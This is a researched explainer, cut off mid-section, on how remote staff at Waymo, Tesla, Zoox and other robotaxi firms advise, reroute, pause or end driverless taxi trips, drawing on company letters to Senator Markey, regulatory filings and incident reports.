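# How remote operators stop, reroute and divert driverless taxis, and where their control ends

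## What remote workers do when a taxi has no driver

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a taxi that software drives with no human driver on board. Passengers order one through a phone app, and it takes them to the address they chose. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Tesla and Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, run smaller ones. Apart from the passenger, the people who can make the car go somewhere else are mostly a small number of workers in offices, often hundreds or thousands of miles away. They have a lot of influence over some things the car does and almost none over others.

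Remote staff deal with driverless taxis that are carrying passengers and with empty ones on their way to a pickup or back to a depot to charge. Diverting an empty car loses the company a little time, but diverting an occupied one also moves the people in it, as when a Waymo carrying two teenagers turned into a car park in San Mateo, California, to wait for the police.

### The driving task and trip instructions

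In an ordinary taxi firm, the driver steers, brakes and watches for cyclists. A dispatcher at the office can cancel the trip or send the driver to a different address, but doesn't control the car.

In a conventional taxi, the driver handles the driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road. The dispatcher gives trip instructions, which are orders about where the car goes or whether the trip continues. In a driverless taxi, the automated driving system (the hardware and software in the car that drive it) takes over the driving task, but people can still give trip instructions.

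Engineers make a similar distinction between driving a car and choosing where it goes. J3016, a vocabulary of automated driving published by the vehicle industry standards body SAE International and last revised in 2021, defines the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The definition excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations, so a remote worker who changes a car's destination is not driving it.

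A company can truthfully say that nobody drives its taxis remotely, even though a remote worker can prevent passengers from reaching the place they asked for. If a worker orders a car to end its trip early, that order is a trip instruction. The software still performs the driving task, which includes finding a gap in the traffic, signalling, choosing a kerb, braking and parking.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

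J3016 also names two kinds of help that a remote person might give with the driving itself. In remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice so that it can continue a trip when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system still performs the whole driving task. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person performs some or all of the driving task in real time, by steering, braking or accelerating over a data link.

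For example, if the cones at a construction site are in an odd pattern, a remote assistant looks at the video and tells the car which lane they close. The car's software then determines whether and when to change lanes. A remote driver would steer the car directly. If the connection is delayed, the assistant's answer arrives late and the car waits a little longer, but a remote driver's late steering could cause a crash.

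In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, published a best practice on remote assistance that builds on the same distinction. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, had pushed for it. As Interiano (2026) summarised it in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, remote assistants may give information or advice but cannot perform the driving task, and the driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The best practice also covers how to train the assistants and how they should respond when a car calls for help.

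Interiano was answering Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey's office says he sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies on February 3, 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and their letters are probably the most detailed public account of this work, though each company was describing itself and chose what to leave out. Six told Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles, while Tesla said its staff may take direct control at very low speed as a last resort.

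Job titles do not reliably show which kind of work a person does. Tesla calls the staff who hold that power "remote assistance operators". Zoox has "TeleGuidance tacticians", Motional has "remote vehicle assistance", and Waymo in 2024 called the same function "fleet response". Waymo also uses "remote assistance" more broadly than J3016 does. Its driving system may send requests for advice even when it could confidently proceed alone, and some requests are unrelated to the road, such as whether the cabin needs cleaning.

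In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, partly to judge whether the work met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. The auditors spent several days at one of the sites and found that Waymo followed the 2023 best practice, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The other letters offer less outside evidence of whether practice fits the definition. However, the industry wrote the best practice itself. It also concerns driving, so the audit leaves open how Waymo uses its power over trips.

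### The jobs at the remote end

Remote assistance agents handle the routine questions. At Waymo, when the driving system sends a request, software matches it with a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent studies the scene and sends an answer, which the driving system may use or reject, then returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that the whole process usually takes seconds. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it solves it before the agent replies.

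Agents have good tools for viewing the road scene. Waymo's 2024 explainer, *Fleet response*, lists live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car detects around it. Agents can also rewind the video to see how a situation arose. Much of their exchange with the car consists of questions and answers, like the one about the cones. In harder cases, an agent can suggest a particular lane or draw a suggested path. This is closer to driving than answering yes or no, but the car still checks the path against what its sensors detect and steers itself.

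It is less clear what agents can see inside the car. The 2024 explainer mentions only exterior cameras, but Waymo's letter to Markey lists checking whether a vehicle is occupied and whether it is clean among the agents' simpler tasks. Both checks would seem to require some view of the cabin. The occupancy check also suggests that the company sometimes needs a person to establish whether a car is empty.

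Other companies set different limits on their remote workers. Motional's letter described the strictest privacy limits. Its agents can use only exterior cameras and sensors, and get no video or sound from the cabin. Zoox shows its tacticians what the car detects, including sound, and what it plans to do next. Unlike Waymo's agents, they also monitor the fleet, but they take no part in a car's decisions until it requests help. Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns each connection from a queue of requests for help.

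The two letters that mention dispatchers differ on whether remote staff resemble them. Markey had compared remote staff to aircraft dispatchers, and McNamara, a former US Navy pilot, rejected the comparison because an aircraft dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end, while a Waymo agent doesn't follow any car. Interiano likened Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Both are fair descriptions of how agents give advice, but neither addresses whether agents can send cars to places, which is the most familiar thing a taxi dispatcher does. Tesla's letter explicitly listed changes of destination among the commands its remote operators can issue.

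Rider support staff are the remote workers passengers are most likely to encounter. They talk to the people in the car and may view the cabin cameras, so they focus on the passengers and the state of the trip, while remote assistance agents focus on the road. Tesla combines the two jobs, so the same remote assistance operators answer requests from the cars and speak over a two-way audio link with riders who ask for help.

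Waymo assigns its most serious cases to an event response team made up of its most senior remote staff, all of them in the United States. The team responds to collisions, deals with the police and the rider, arranges towing, and gathers the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that Waymo needs for its reports to regulators. Much of this work does not begin with a request from the car. A police officer, for example, may want something from the company when the car is having no difficulty with the road. Waymo counts the team as part of remote assistance, so the statement that "remote assistance only gives advice" describes the team's role in driving but omits much of its other work.

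The last group works at the roadside. When a car has stopped and cannot continue even with remote advice, Waymo may send a crew to retrieve it by manual takeover, in which a person switches off the automated driving system, gets in and drives. Motional also keeps field staff near its cars for problems that its remote agents cannot solve. Roadside workers can look around, speak to bystanders and make full use of the steering wheel and pedals, but they take time to reach the car.

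### How many people, and how many cars

Waymo published its staffing figures on February 17, 2026, in its letter to Markey and in a blog post. About 70 remote assistance agents, including the event response team, were on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo gave no figure for rider support staff.

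There are about 43 cars for each agent on duty, but some are parked or charging at any moment, so the number in service per agent is lower. Averaged over the week, there are roughly 34 rides and 340 miles of driving per agent per hour, though demand varies by day and time. At anything like that rate, agents could not watch every ride, which fits Waymo's account that they answer questions and then move on.

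About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* noted that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. Outside vendors run the Philippine operation under Waymo's supervision. The agents there need a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them on local road rules in the American cities but sends the most complex emergencies to the event response team. If a car has been in a crash or has attracted the police, the person handling the matter should therefore be in the United States.

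The fleet has grown since then. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported 4,000 cars in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, added an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and reported more than half a million paid rides a week. The service covered 15 American cities at the end of October, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Las Vegas is one of the newer ones. Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app on October 14 (Waymo, 2026).

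The cars are spread unevenly across cities. Bloomberg estimates from the start of September, relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. The remote agents, by contrast, work from a shared pool, and when one centre has an outage, another takes over its work.

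At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer, because requests per mile have been falling as the software improves. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it because Waymo declined to give Markey the number of requests or its ratio of operators to vehicles, calling both confidential. Axios reported that none of the seven companies disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

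Tesla's fleet size is harder to determine. The company told Markey that it had run what it calls a fully autonomous service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, with remote staff there and in Palo Alto, California. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that the state's vehicle register listed that many of Tesla's two-seat robotaxis by late November 2026. Riders had logged only 518 of them. Neither number is a count of working taxis, because a registered car may not be in service and a car that no rider has logged may still be carrying people. A month earlier, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) found just 34 cars covering the whole Houston service area.

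Zoox told Markey that all its tacticians work in the United States, across several centres, but did not say how many tacticians or robotaxis it has. It said that when tacticians are busy, it can call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. Markey sent questions only to companies operating in the United States, so there is no comparable letter from Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, one of the main driverless taxi services in China.

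## How remote staff can change, pause or end a trip

Remote staff can give a car a new destination, tell it to pull over, end the trip, hold the car where it is, lock or unlock the doors, talk to the people inside, restart the car's computers and send someone to the scene. No company has publicly described its staff doing all of these, and some are known only from accounts of incidents. An instruction is a diversion if it comes from someone other than the passenger and either sends the car away from the chosen destination or ends the trip early.

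### Where companies describe these powers

Much of the detail comes from California, where a company must give the state's Public Utilities Commission a passenger safety plan before it can charge for driverless rides. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the topics the plan must cover, including how the company will reduce risks to passengers, deal with hostile people inside or outside the car, help passengers get in and out safely, and let them reach staff during a ride. The list does not include when staff may overrule a passenger's choice of destination, so Waymo's plan mentions that power only under other headings, such as lost property or assault.

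The commission's staff check only whether a plan covers the required topics, and they reject objections about anything else. In early 2026, San Diego's transit agency protested that stopped Waymos could block streets and trolley tracks. The staff replied that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for safe operation on public roads. In May they asked Waymo for more detail on unaccompanied minors and rider safety during major disruptions, and they approved the plan in August.

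Waymo had filed that plan in January with its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Comparing it with an older version, filed with *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), shows what changed in ten months. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until late 2023, went through the same process and attached an updated plan to its application to expand (Cruise, 2022).

In March 2026 a commission official confirmed that Tesla's Bay Area ride service did not have to report under the state's autonomous vehicle programme, according to Electrek (2026). The best account of what Tesla's staff can do is therefore the letter the company sent Senator Markey that month. For Zoox, the most useful documents are its *Rider Manual* (2025) and *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025).

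These self-descriptions are good evidence that a power exists, but not of how often staff use it. The commission collects figures on "stoppage events", which Electrek describes as cases where a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention. But a total would combine cars stuck behind a lorry with cars that staff had chosen to stop.

The table separates the powers that companies have documented from those that outsiders can only infer. "No account" means that these documents do not describe the power, though staff may still have it.

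| Instruction | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the destination | Documented for passengers, and for staff recovering lost property. Inferred for staff when passengers are on board | Documented for staff | No account |
| Pull over | Documented for passengers and staff | Inferred from the power to change the destination | Documented for passengers and staff |
| End the trip | Documented for passengers and staff | No account | Documented for passengers and staff |
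| Hold the car still | Documented for staff at pickup. Inferred during a trip | No account | No account |
| Lock or unlock doors | Documented for passengers | Documented for staff | Documented for passengers and staff (opening only) |
| Speak to the cabin | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Restart the computers | No account | Documented for staff | No account |
| Send a crew | Documented | Documented | Documented |

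### Changing the destination

On an ordinary Waymo trip, passengers have more documented control over the destination than remote staff do. Passengers can change the dropoff on the in-car screen or in the app, even after the car has arrived. They can also press "Pull ahead" to ask the car to move to the next place where it can stop. The screen first shows the proposed spot, and the passenger can accept or cancel.

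The clearest documented case of staff redirecting a Waymo involves lost property. Waymo told the commission that a passenger who leaves a bag behind can ask rider support to have the car returned to a Waymo facility. The passenger has already got out by then, so the car is normally empty when staff redirect it.

Diverting an occupied car requires no obvious extra technology, and the San Mateo incident indicates that Waymo can do it. But the January plan does not specify who may order a diversion or on what grounds. The supplement Waymo filed in May covers at least one possible reason, since it describes the company's procedures when it identifies an unaccompanied minor.

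Tesla's letter is more explicit, listing changes of waypoint as well as destination among its operators' commands. A waypoint is an intermediate point on a route, so an operator could presumably add a stop or send the car down another street without changing the destination.

Tesla told Markey that its operators connect only after a car or a rider requests help. If so, they could not reroute a car just because the police called, but they could after a request from the car or rider. Tesla did not say whether the rider has to agree to the new destination.

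A Tesla can reject a remote operator's command, at least in some circumstances. Its systems check connection quality and the vehicle's health before accepting any command, and some functions may be unavailable to the operator depending on the situation. Waymo has described its cars' ability to reject advice mainly in relation to driving, such as when a suggested path has become unsafe. A new destination is less likely to need rejecting for safety reasons, because the car still does the driving.

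### Pulling over and ending the trip

A Waymo passenger who wants to get out early presses "Pull over" on the in-car screen or in the app. The screen and speakers confirm the request and announce that the car is looking for a safe spot. The passenger can cancel the request.

The car then chooses where to stop, considering the laws on stopping and parking, the passenger's convenience and the effect on traffic. It relies on its detailed maps of the road and on its sensors, which can detect an open stretch of kerb, for instance. According to Waymo, the car uses the same approach for routine dropoffs and for rarer events in which it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe stopped state for a car that cannot continue. A car asked to pull over may therefore drive some way before it can park properly.

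Rider support can also end a trip without the passenger's agreement. If an agent sees or hears potentially criminal behaviour by a rider, the agent ends the trip, the car pulls over at a safe location and the agent calls 911. If someone tampers with the external sensors, the car stops by itself and the system alerts rider support, which may then end the trip.

According to Waymo, ending the trip allows the car to pull over. The two may well be a single command, where the agent cancels the trip and the software parks the car. The plan mentions cancelling a pullover only for passengers who started it themselves. Waymo has not said explicitly whether a rider whom staff are removing for an assault could cancel the pullover and continue the trip, though it would be strange if they could.

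Zoox passengers can press "Pull Over" on the touchscreen, but the car pulls over only after support staff speak to the riders to confirm the request. This step guards against a child or an accidental touch ending the ride, though it also makes the passenger's control depend on someone answering. Staff can start a pullover themselves, and the company may end a ride if passengers refuse to wear their seat belts. Zoox warns riders that the car may not pull over immediately, because it will wait until conditions are safe.

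Cruise's cars had a physical END RIDE button as well as a control in the app. A physical button is probably easier to find in the dark, or in a panic, than a label on a touchscreen. Cruise's *Keeping our ridehail platform safe* also promised riders a notification when a remote adviser was assisting the car.

The car controls where and when it stops, so on a road with nowhere suitable, it could take a long time to end a trip. None of these companies describes a car that rejects a request to end a trip outright, but a long delay would feel much the same to a passenger who wants to get out.

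An empty car is simpler to manage because there is no passenger to object. If staff cancel its trip to a pickup, the person who booked it has to wait for another car, and the empty car still needs somewhere to go or park.

### Holding the car and opening the doors

Waymo's plan documents only one hold, a delayed departure that passengers can request from rider support if they have trouble finding or reaching the car.

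Waymo's documents offer less evidence that staff can pause a car mid-trip. The San Mateo car waited for the police, so staff evidently have some way to keep a car where it is. They might do this by ending the trip and not assigning the car another. Motional, by contrast, told Markey that in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene, its agents may tell a car to stop safely while they assess the situation.

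A hold matters much less if the passengers can get out. Tesla's list of commands includes locking and unlocking the doors. An operator could unlock the car for a rider whose phone has died or lock it to keep a stranger out, but locking might also keep a passenger in. Tesla's letter to Markey gives no rules for using either command, including when an operator may lock an occupied car, and does not state whether the inside handle would still open the door.

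According to Waymo's plan, the in-car screen has a "Lock Door" button for the passenger, and the car unlocks at pickup when the rider taps the app or comes close enough. At the end of a trip, the passenger opens the door, and the car gives a warning if it detects a cyclist or another road user approaching.

Zoox's manual has the most detailed instructions for getting out:

- Once the car has parked somewhere safe to leave, passengers can open the kerbside doors from the touchscreen. After a pullover that the passenger requested, support staff help to open them.
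- If the touchscreen doesn't work, the passenger calls support, and staff open the doors remotely.
- If support tells the passenger to leave at once, or nobody can be reached, the passenger can pull an Emergency Door Handle beside the seats while pushing on the door.

Zoox also asks passengers to stay seated after an unexpected stop until the car moves off or support contacts them. This is sensible in the middle of a busy road, but it means that, outside an emergency, the company expects to decide when passengers get out, even though they have a mechanical way to open the doors.

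### Speaking, restarting and sending help

Staff can give passengers spoken instructions in almost any situation, because the car doesn't have to do anything. Any Waymo passenger, including someone travelling on a friend's account, can press a button on the screen to talk to rider support. Agents can also start the conversation, for instance if the car detects an unfastened seat belt. Waymo says staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Passengers can also dial 911 from the app.

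In Zoox's taxis, an Emergency Call Button above each row of seats calls support. The name could mislead people, and the manual states more than once that the button does not contact 911. The person who answers can call the emergency services, tell the car to pull over, or both. Support staff may also use live sound and video from the cabin.

Staff can also communicate with people outside the car. Waymo's agents can choose recorded messages to play through the external speakers, such as one asking another driver to back up. Zoox tells the emergency services that its cars have two-way audio on the doors, so someone on the pavement can talk to a remote operator.

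Only Tesla lists restarting the computers as an option. The letter does not explain which systems an operator can restart or what the passenger experiences during a restart. An operator would presumably want the car stopped first, since nobody inside can drive it.

If these remote measures fail, the company can send a roadside crew, and Tesla mentions field representatives who do the same job. The passenger can wait or leave. Under Waymo's 2026 plan, staff can also hail another Waymo so the passenger can finish the journey.

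Waymo's wording on sending roadside crews has become less definite. In the 2025 plan, it told the commission that if a car could not keep driving itself, the roadside team "will be promptly dispatched to the scene", and that the team might help the riders there. In the 2026 version, the company "may" send the team or a towing firm, and a replacement car comes first. A second taxi is probably more useful than a mechanic for most passengers, but it is less useful to someone who cannot safely leave the first one.

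### A city trip that ends halfway

Suppose two people take a three-mile Waymo ride across San Francisco. Halfway along, one starts kicking the screen, and the other wants the car to stop. The steps below follow Waymo's plan, but the street details are made up.

1. The second passenger presses the rider support button. An agent may take up to a minute to answer. At 25 miles an hour the car could cover about 2,200 feet in that time, or four-tenths of a mile, and it is still heading for the original address.
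2. The agent sees live information about the trip and talks to the passengers through the car's speakers. The agent may also be able to see the damage on the cabin cameras.
3. The agent decides that this is potentially criminal behaviour and ends the trip.
4. The car starts looking for somewhere to stop. The next block has a fire hydrant and a bus stop, so the car drives past both. There is a gap at the kerb on the block after that, but a cyclist is riding alongside.
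5. The car lets the cyclist go by, signals, slows down and pulls into the gap. If a delivery van had taken the space first, the car would have gone on to look for another.
6. The car is now parked. A symbol on its roof sensor tells other road users that someone is getting out, and the car warns the passengers if anyone is approaching the door.
7. The agent calls 911, if they have not already done so, and can arrange another car for the passenger who did nothing wrong.

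Most of the delay comes in the first step, when the passenger waits for an agent, and the fourth, when the car looks for a space. The agent can do little about either. The second passenger could have skipped the first three steps by pressing "Pull over", as long as the other passenger did not cancel it. In a straightforward case, pressing the button is likely to be faster than asking an agent.

### When the car keeps going

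In that example, the software works and there is a space at the kerb. In two incidents, the software itself was the problem.

In December 2024 Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, took a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to the airport. The car kept circling a car park instead of leaving it. Johns filmed the ride while talking to a support agent on the phone, and the video spread widely when the news media picked it up in January 2025. Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes, the car then took Johns to the airport, and a software update had since dealt with the problem.

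In principle, the staff could have given the car a new destination, which might have made the software plan a fresh route. They could also have ended the trip, which should have made the car look for a nearby place to stop, and there are many in a car park. But the car would have had to carry out either instruction with the same software that was failing to find the exit. A change of plan might have fixed the problem at once if the fault lay only in the route to the airport, but otherwise the car might have gone on circling.

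The agent could not drive the car either, because Waymo does not use remote driving. The company's only tool for moving a car directly is meant for getting a stopped car off a fast road at walking pace. A crew would probably have needed more than five minutes to arrive, and would then have had to deal with a moving car. The agent's most dependable option was to keep talking to Johns.

Elliot Slade's ride was more dangerous. In May 2026 he and his fiancé were about five minutes into a trip back to San Francisco along Highway 101 when their Waymo reached a construction zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, Slade said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The taxi eventually left the construction zone, took an exit and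 ended up in a residential neighbourhood, and Slade took an Uber home.

Slade does not mention whether anyone pressed "Pull over" or spoke to rider support, so it is unclear whether the commands failed or nobody used them. If the car had been doing 55 miles an hour and an agent had taken a minute to answer, the car would have gone almost another mile before the agent could end the trip. It would then have started looking for a safe place to stop, but a freeway construction zone may not have one, and a sudden stop among the cones could have put the passengers and the road crew at risk.

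A car might leave at the next exit because it had received an order to pull over and could find nowhere to stop on the freeway, or because it had planned a new route by itself. Outsiders can't tell which happened without Waymo's records.

ABC7 reported that federal records showed seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that month. Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted their use of freeways while it worked on how they handle construction zones. Those measures apply to the whole fleet before a trip begins, and they address this kind of fault better than a support agent trying to end one ride while the car is moving fast.

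### When people outside block the car

The opposite problem is a car that has stopped and can't leave. In autumn 2024 a woman in San Francisco filmed two men standing in front of her Waymo and asking for her phone number. The car stayed still, as it should with people in its way. A human driver might have edged forward until the men moved, or reversed out. A driverless taxi is much more cautious about doing either when people are close by, so anyone who knows this can hold one in place by standing in front of it.

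Ending the trip is of little use here, because the car is already stationary and the passenger would be left in the place they want to get away from. It is usually better to keep the trip going so that the car can move off when the way is clear. If there is space behind, an agent may be able to suggest a path out, but the car will check it for people first. Tesla's operators can move a car a short distance, with the same limitation.

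The staff can still call the police, stay on the line, and play a message through the external speakers. The passenger can use the "Lock Door" button and call 911 directly. A replacement taxi doesn't help until the passenger can safely walk to it.

Waymo has added to these tools since the San Francisco incident. In the 2025 plan, one of the messages for people outside was a warning that the car had detected unsafe behaviour and that "authorities may be contacted". The 2026 version reads "Stop. Authorities are on their way." Waymo also told the commission that in threatening situations the screen or app may offer passengers a button to request urgent help and another to sound the horn.

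These are improvements, and the urgent-help button may be the most valuable, since a frightened passenger should not have to explain the problem to someone expecting a routine call. The horn and the message may drive off people who don't want attention, but they will do less against someone who is determined to stay or who knows that the police are ten minutes away. A locked door is the passenger's main protection until that person moves or an officer arrives.

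## How remote advice becomes movement on the road

When remote staff change a taxi's destination, the car's software still works out how to drive there. Remote assistance affects the driving more directly, because an agent's answer can determine whether a stopped car moves and which way it goes. All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Yet in January 2026 a Waymo in Austin, Texas, followed a wrong answer from an agent and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

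### One request from start to finish

In the earlier construction site example, an odd pattern of cones narrows two lanes to one. Some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so the software has little confidence about which lane is open. Miller (2026) uses this example to explain remote assistance in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, and the companies' own accounts provide much of the detail.

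Motional's cars make a controlled stop before requesting help, and most of their exchanges with agents happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's cars may send a question while still driving, since some requests are only a precaution.

The form of the request limits what the agent can change. For the cone problem, the car sends a closed question, such as which lane the cones close. Cars from Motional and May Mobility can also send their own plan for the agent to approve. A Motional agent can instead suggest a better path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pickup area.

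An agent's approval can also release the car from one of its usual restrictions. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo's cars normally keep off private driveways, but in one case in Waymo's 2024 explainer, an agent guided a car on a narrow, blocked street to make extra room for a truck. Here the agent gives the car permission as well as information, so more is at stake if the agent is wrong.

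When the car asks about the cones, the agent looks at the video and answers that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The car then uses its sensors to check whether it has a clear view of the left lane, whether anything is in the way, and whether the answer fits the positions of the cones. If all three checks pass, the car drives into the left lane. If not, it can ask for clarification or stay where it is.

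A car can also accept a suggestion but wait before acting on it. In a video that Waymo cited in its letter to Markey, an agent suggests a path, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make space, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. May Mobility's software can delay, adjust or reject a suggested route. If a car rejects every suggestion, it stays where it is, and a roadside crew may have to fetch it.

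The companies log these exchanges, so they could presumably count how often their cars reject advice. None of them gave Markey a figure.

### How far staff can move a car themselves

Some companies have designed their vehicles so that remote staff cannot drive them. May Mobility's agents have no access to the systems that control speed, braking and steering, and Motional's driving system cannot hand over control to a remote worker. Aurora presented the same restriction as a security measure, because it leaves no remote driving controls for an intruder to take over. The drawback is that someone has to travel to a stuck vehicle if remote advice doesn't help.

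Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road comes close to remote driving. If the car is in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the event response team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph. The car travels a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

It is hard to say whether this is advice or control. Waymo calls it a prompt, but the person sending it determines when the car moves and has some influence over its direction, which is more than an agent does when answering a question about cones. Waymo did not tell Markey whether the car can refuse the prompt. At 2 mph, a car would take about 14 seconds to travel 40 feet, which is a long time beside fast traffic but much shorter than the wait for a crew.

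Tesla's operators can do more. As a last resort, an operator can take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla told Markey in a letter that the car must be stationary when direct control begins, which is a slightly stricter condition. Operators also have a separate "nudge" command for moving a car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. The stated purpose of direct control is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

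A Tesla operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and its driving system grants access, so the operator cannot take over a car that is malfunctioning at speed. If a fault prevents the system from granting access, the operator may be unable to move the car at all. Tesla described the control as limited in duration and scope but gave no maximum time or distance.

Some Chinese companies rely more on remote driving. According to Miller, Baidu and WeRide employ remote operators who can drive their vehicles. Miller gives no speed limits for this remote driving.

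The table shows what the seven companies disclosed about direct control and about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. The latency figures are one-way and come from the letters and follow-up correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Direct remote movement | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
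| May Mobility | None | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Motional | None | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | No figure published |
| Nuro | None | 200 milliseconds | No figure published |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 2 mph prompt, unused outside training | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | No figure published |
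| Zoox | None | No figure published | 333 milliseconds |

### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

Latency delays both the video a remote driver sees and the commands the driver sends back. During this round-trip delay, the car carries on as before, covering a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 mph, or about 14.7 feet per second, a car travels about 4.4 feet during a 0.3-second delay.

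| Speed | Distance in 0.3 seconds | Distance in 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.9 feet (0.3 m) | 1.5 feet (0.4 m) |
| 10 mph | 4.4 feet (1.3 m) | 7.3 feet (2.2 m) |
| 45 mph | 19.8 feet (6.0 m) | 33 feet (10.1 m) |

The two delays are double Waymo's median one-way figures for its American and Philippine centres. Doubling is approximate, because signals can travel faster in one direction than the other. At Motional the round trip would be about 0.38 seconds, most of it the time information takes to get from the car to the agent.

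The table also leaves out human reaction time. If a remote driver takes one second to notice a pedestrian and brake, the car travels another 15 feet at 10 mph, or another 66 feet at 45 mph, before the command is sent. The companies' low speed limits therefore make sense. At 2 mph, a car travels about 18 inches during half a second of latency. At Tesla's cap of 10 mph, it would travel about half a car's length in that time, but Tesla did not disclose its latency, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual distance for its cars.

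Advice is different because the car keeps driving itself, or stays stopped, while it waits. An exchange at Waymo usually takes a few seconds, and most of that time must be the agent looking at the scene and choosing a response. If the exchange takes five seconds, using an agent in the Philippines rather than Arizona adds about 0.2 seconds, or 4%, which is unlikely to change the outcome for a taxi waiting beside some cones.

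The scene can still change in five seconds. Even with a perfect network, a cyclist can arrive or a bus can put out its stop arm after the agent has looked. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the tactician's video or audio was out of date. May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands. These protections are probably more useful than cutting the connection delay by 100 milliseconds, as long as the car can detect what has changed.

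Markey's office is more concerned about latency. In its report, the office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and questions whether an agent could give useful guidance in a dangerous situation with a delay of 333 or 500 milliseconds. But it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Comparing remote assistance with remote driving would be fair if cars depended on agents to escape sudden danger. The companies deny that they do, and the report gives no example of a moving car that needed an agent's answer within a fraction of a second.

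Waymo also argued that the network affects latency much more than distance does, since its two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that Waymo's slower overseas connections undermine this. That objection has some merit for the Philippines. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel 11,000 kilometres through optical fibre, roughly the distance from San Francisco to Manila, so distance probably explains about half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Waymo has the stronger argument on whether the extra delay matters for advice.

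Remote agents are of little use for avoiding crashes, and Waymo says its requests for help are not meant for that. A collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, shows how the work is divided between the car and the remote agent. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph near a school when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two other vehicles. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

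The car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Waymo says its cars should pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation, but this one apparently did not move until the agent gave it directions. The girl had walked to the kerb on that side of the road, so staying still at first may well have been safest.

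### A wrong answer about a school bus

Eleven days earlier, another agent in Novi had given the wrong answer to a vehicle in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road had two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

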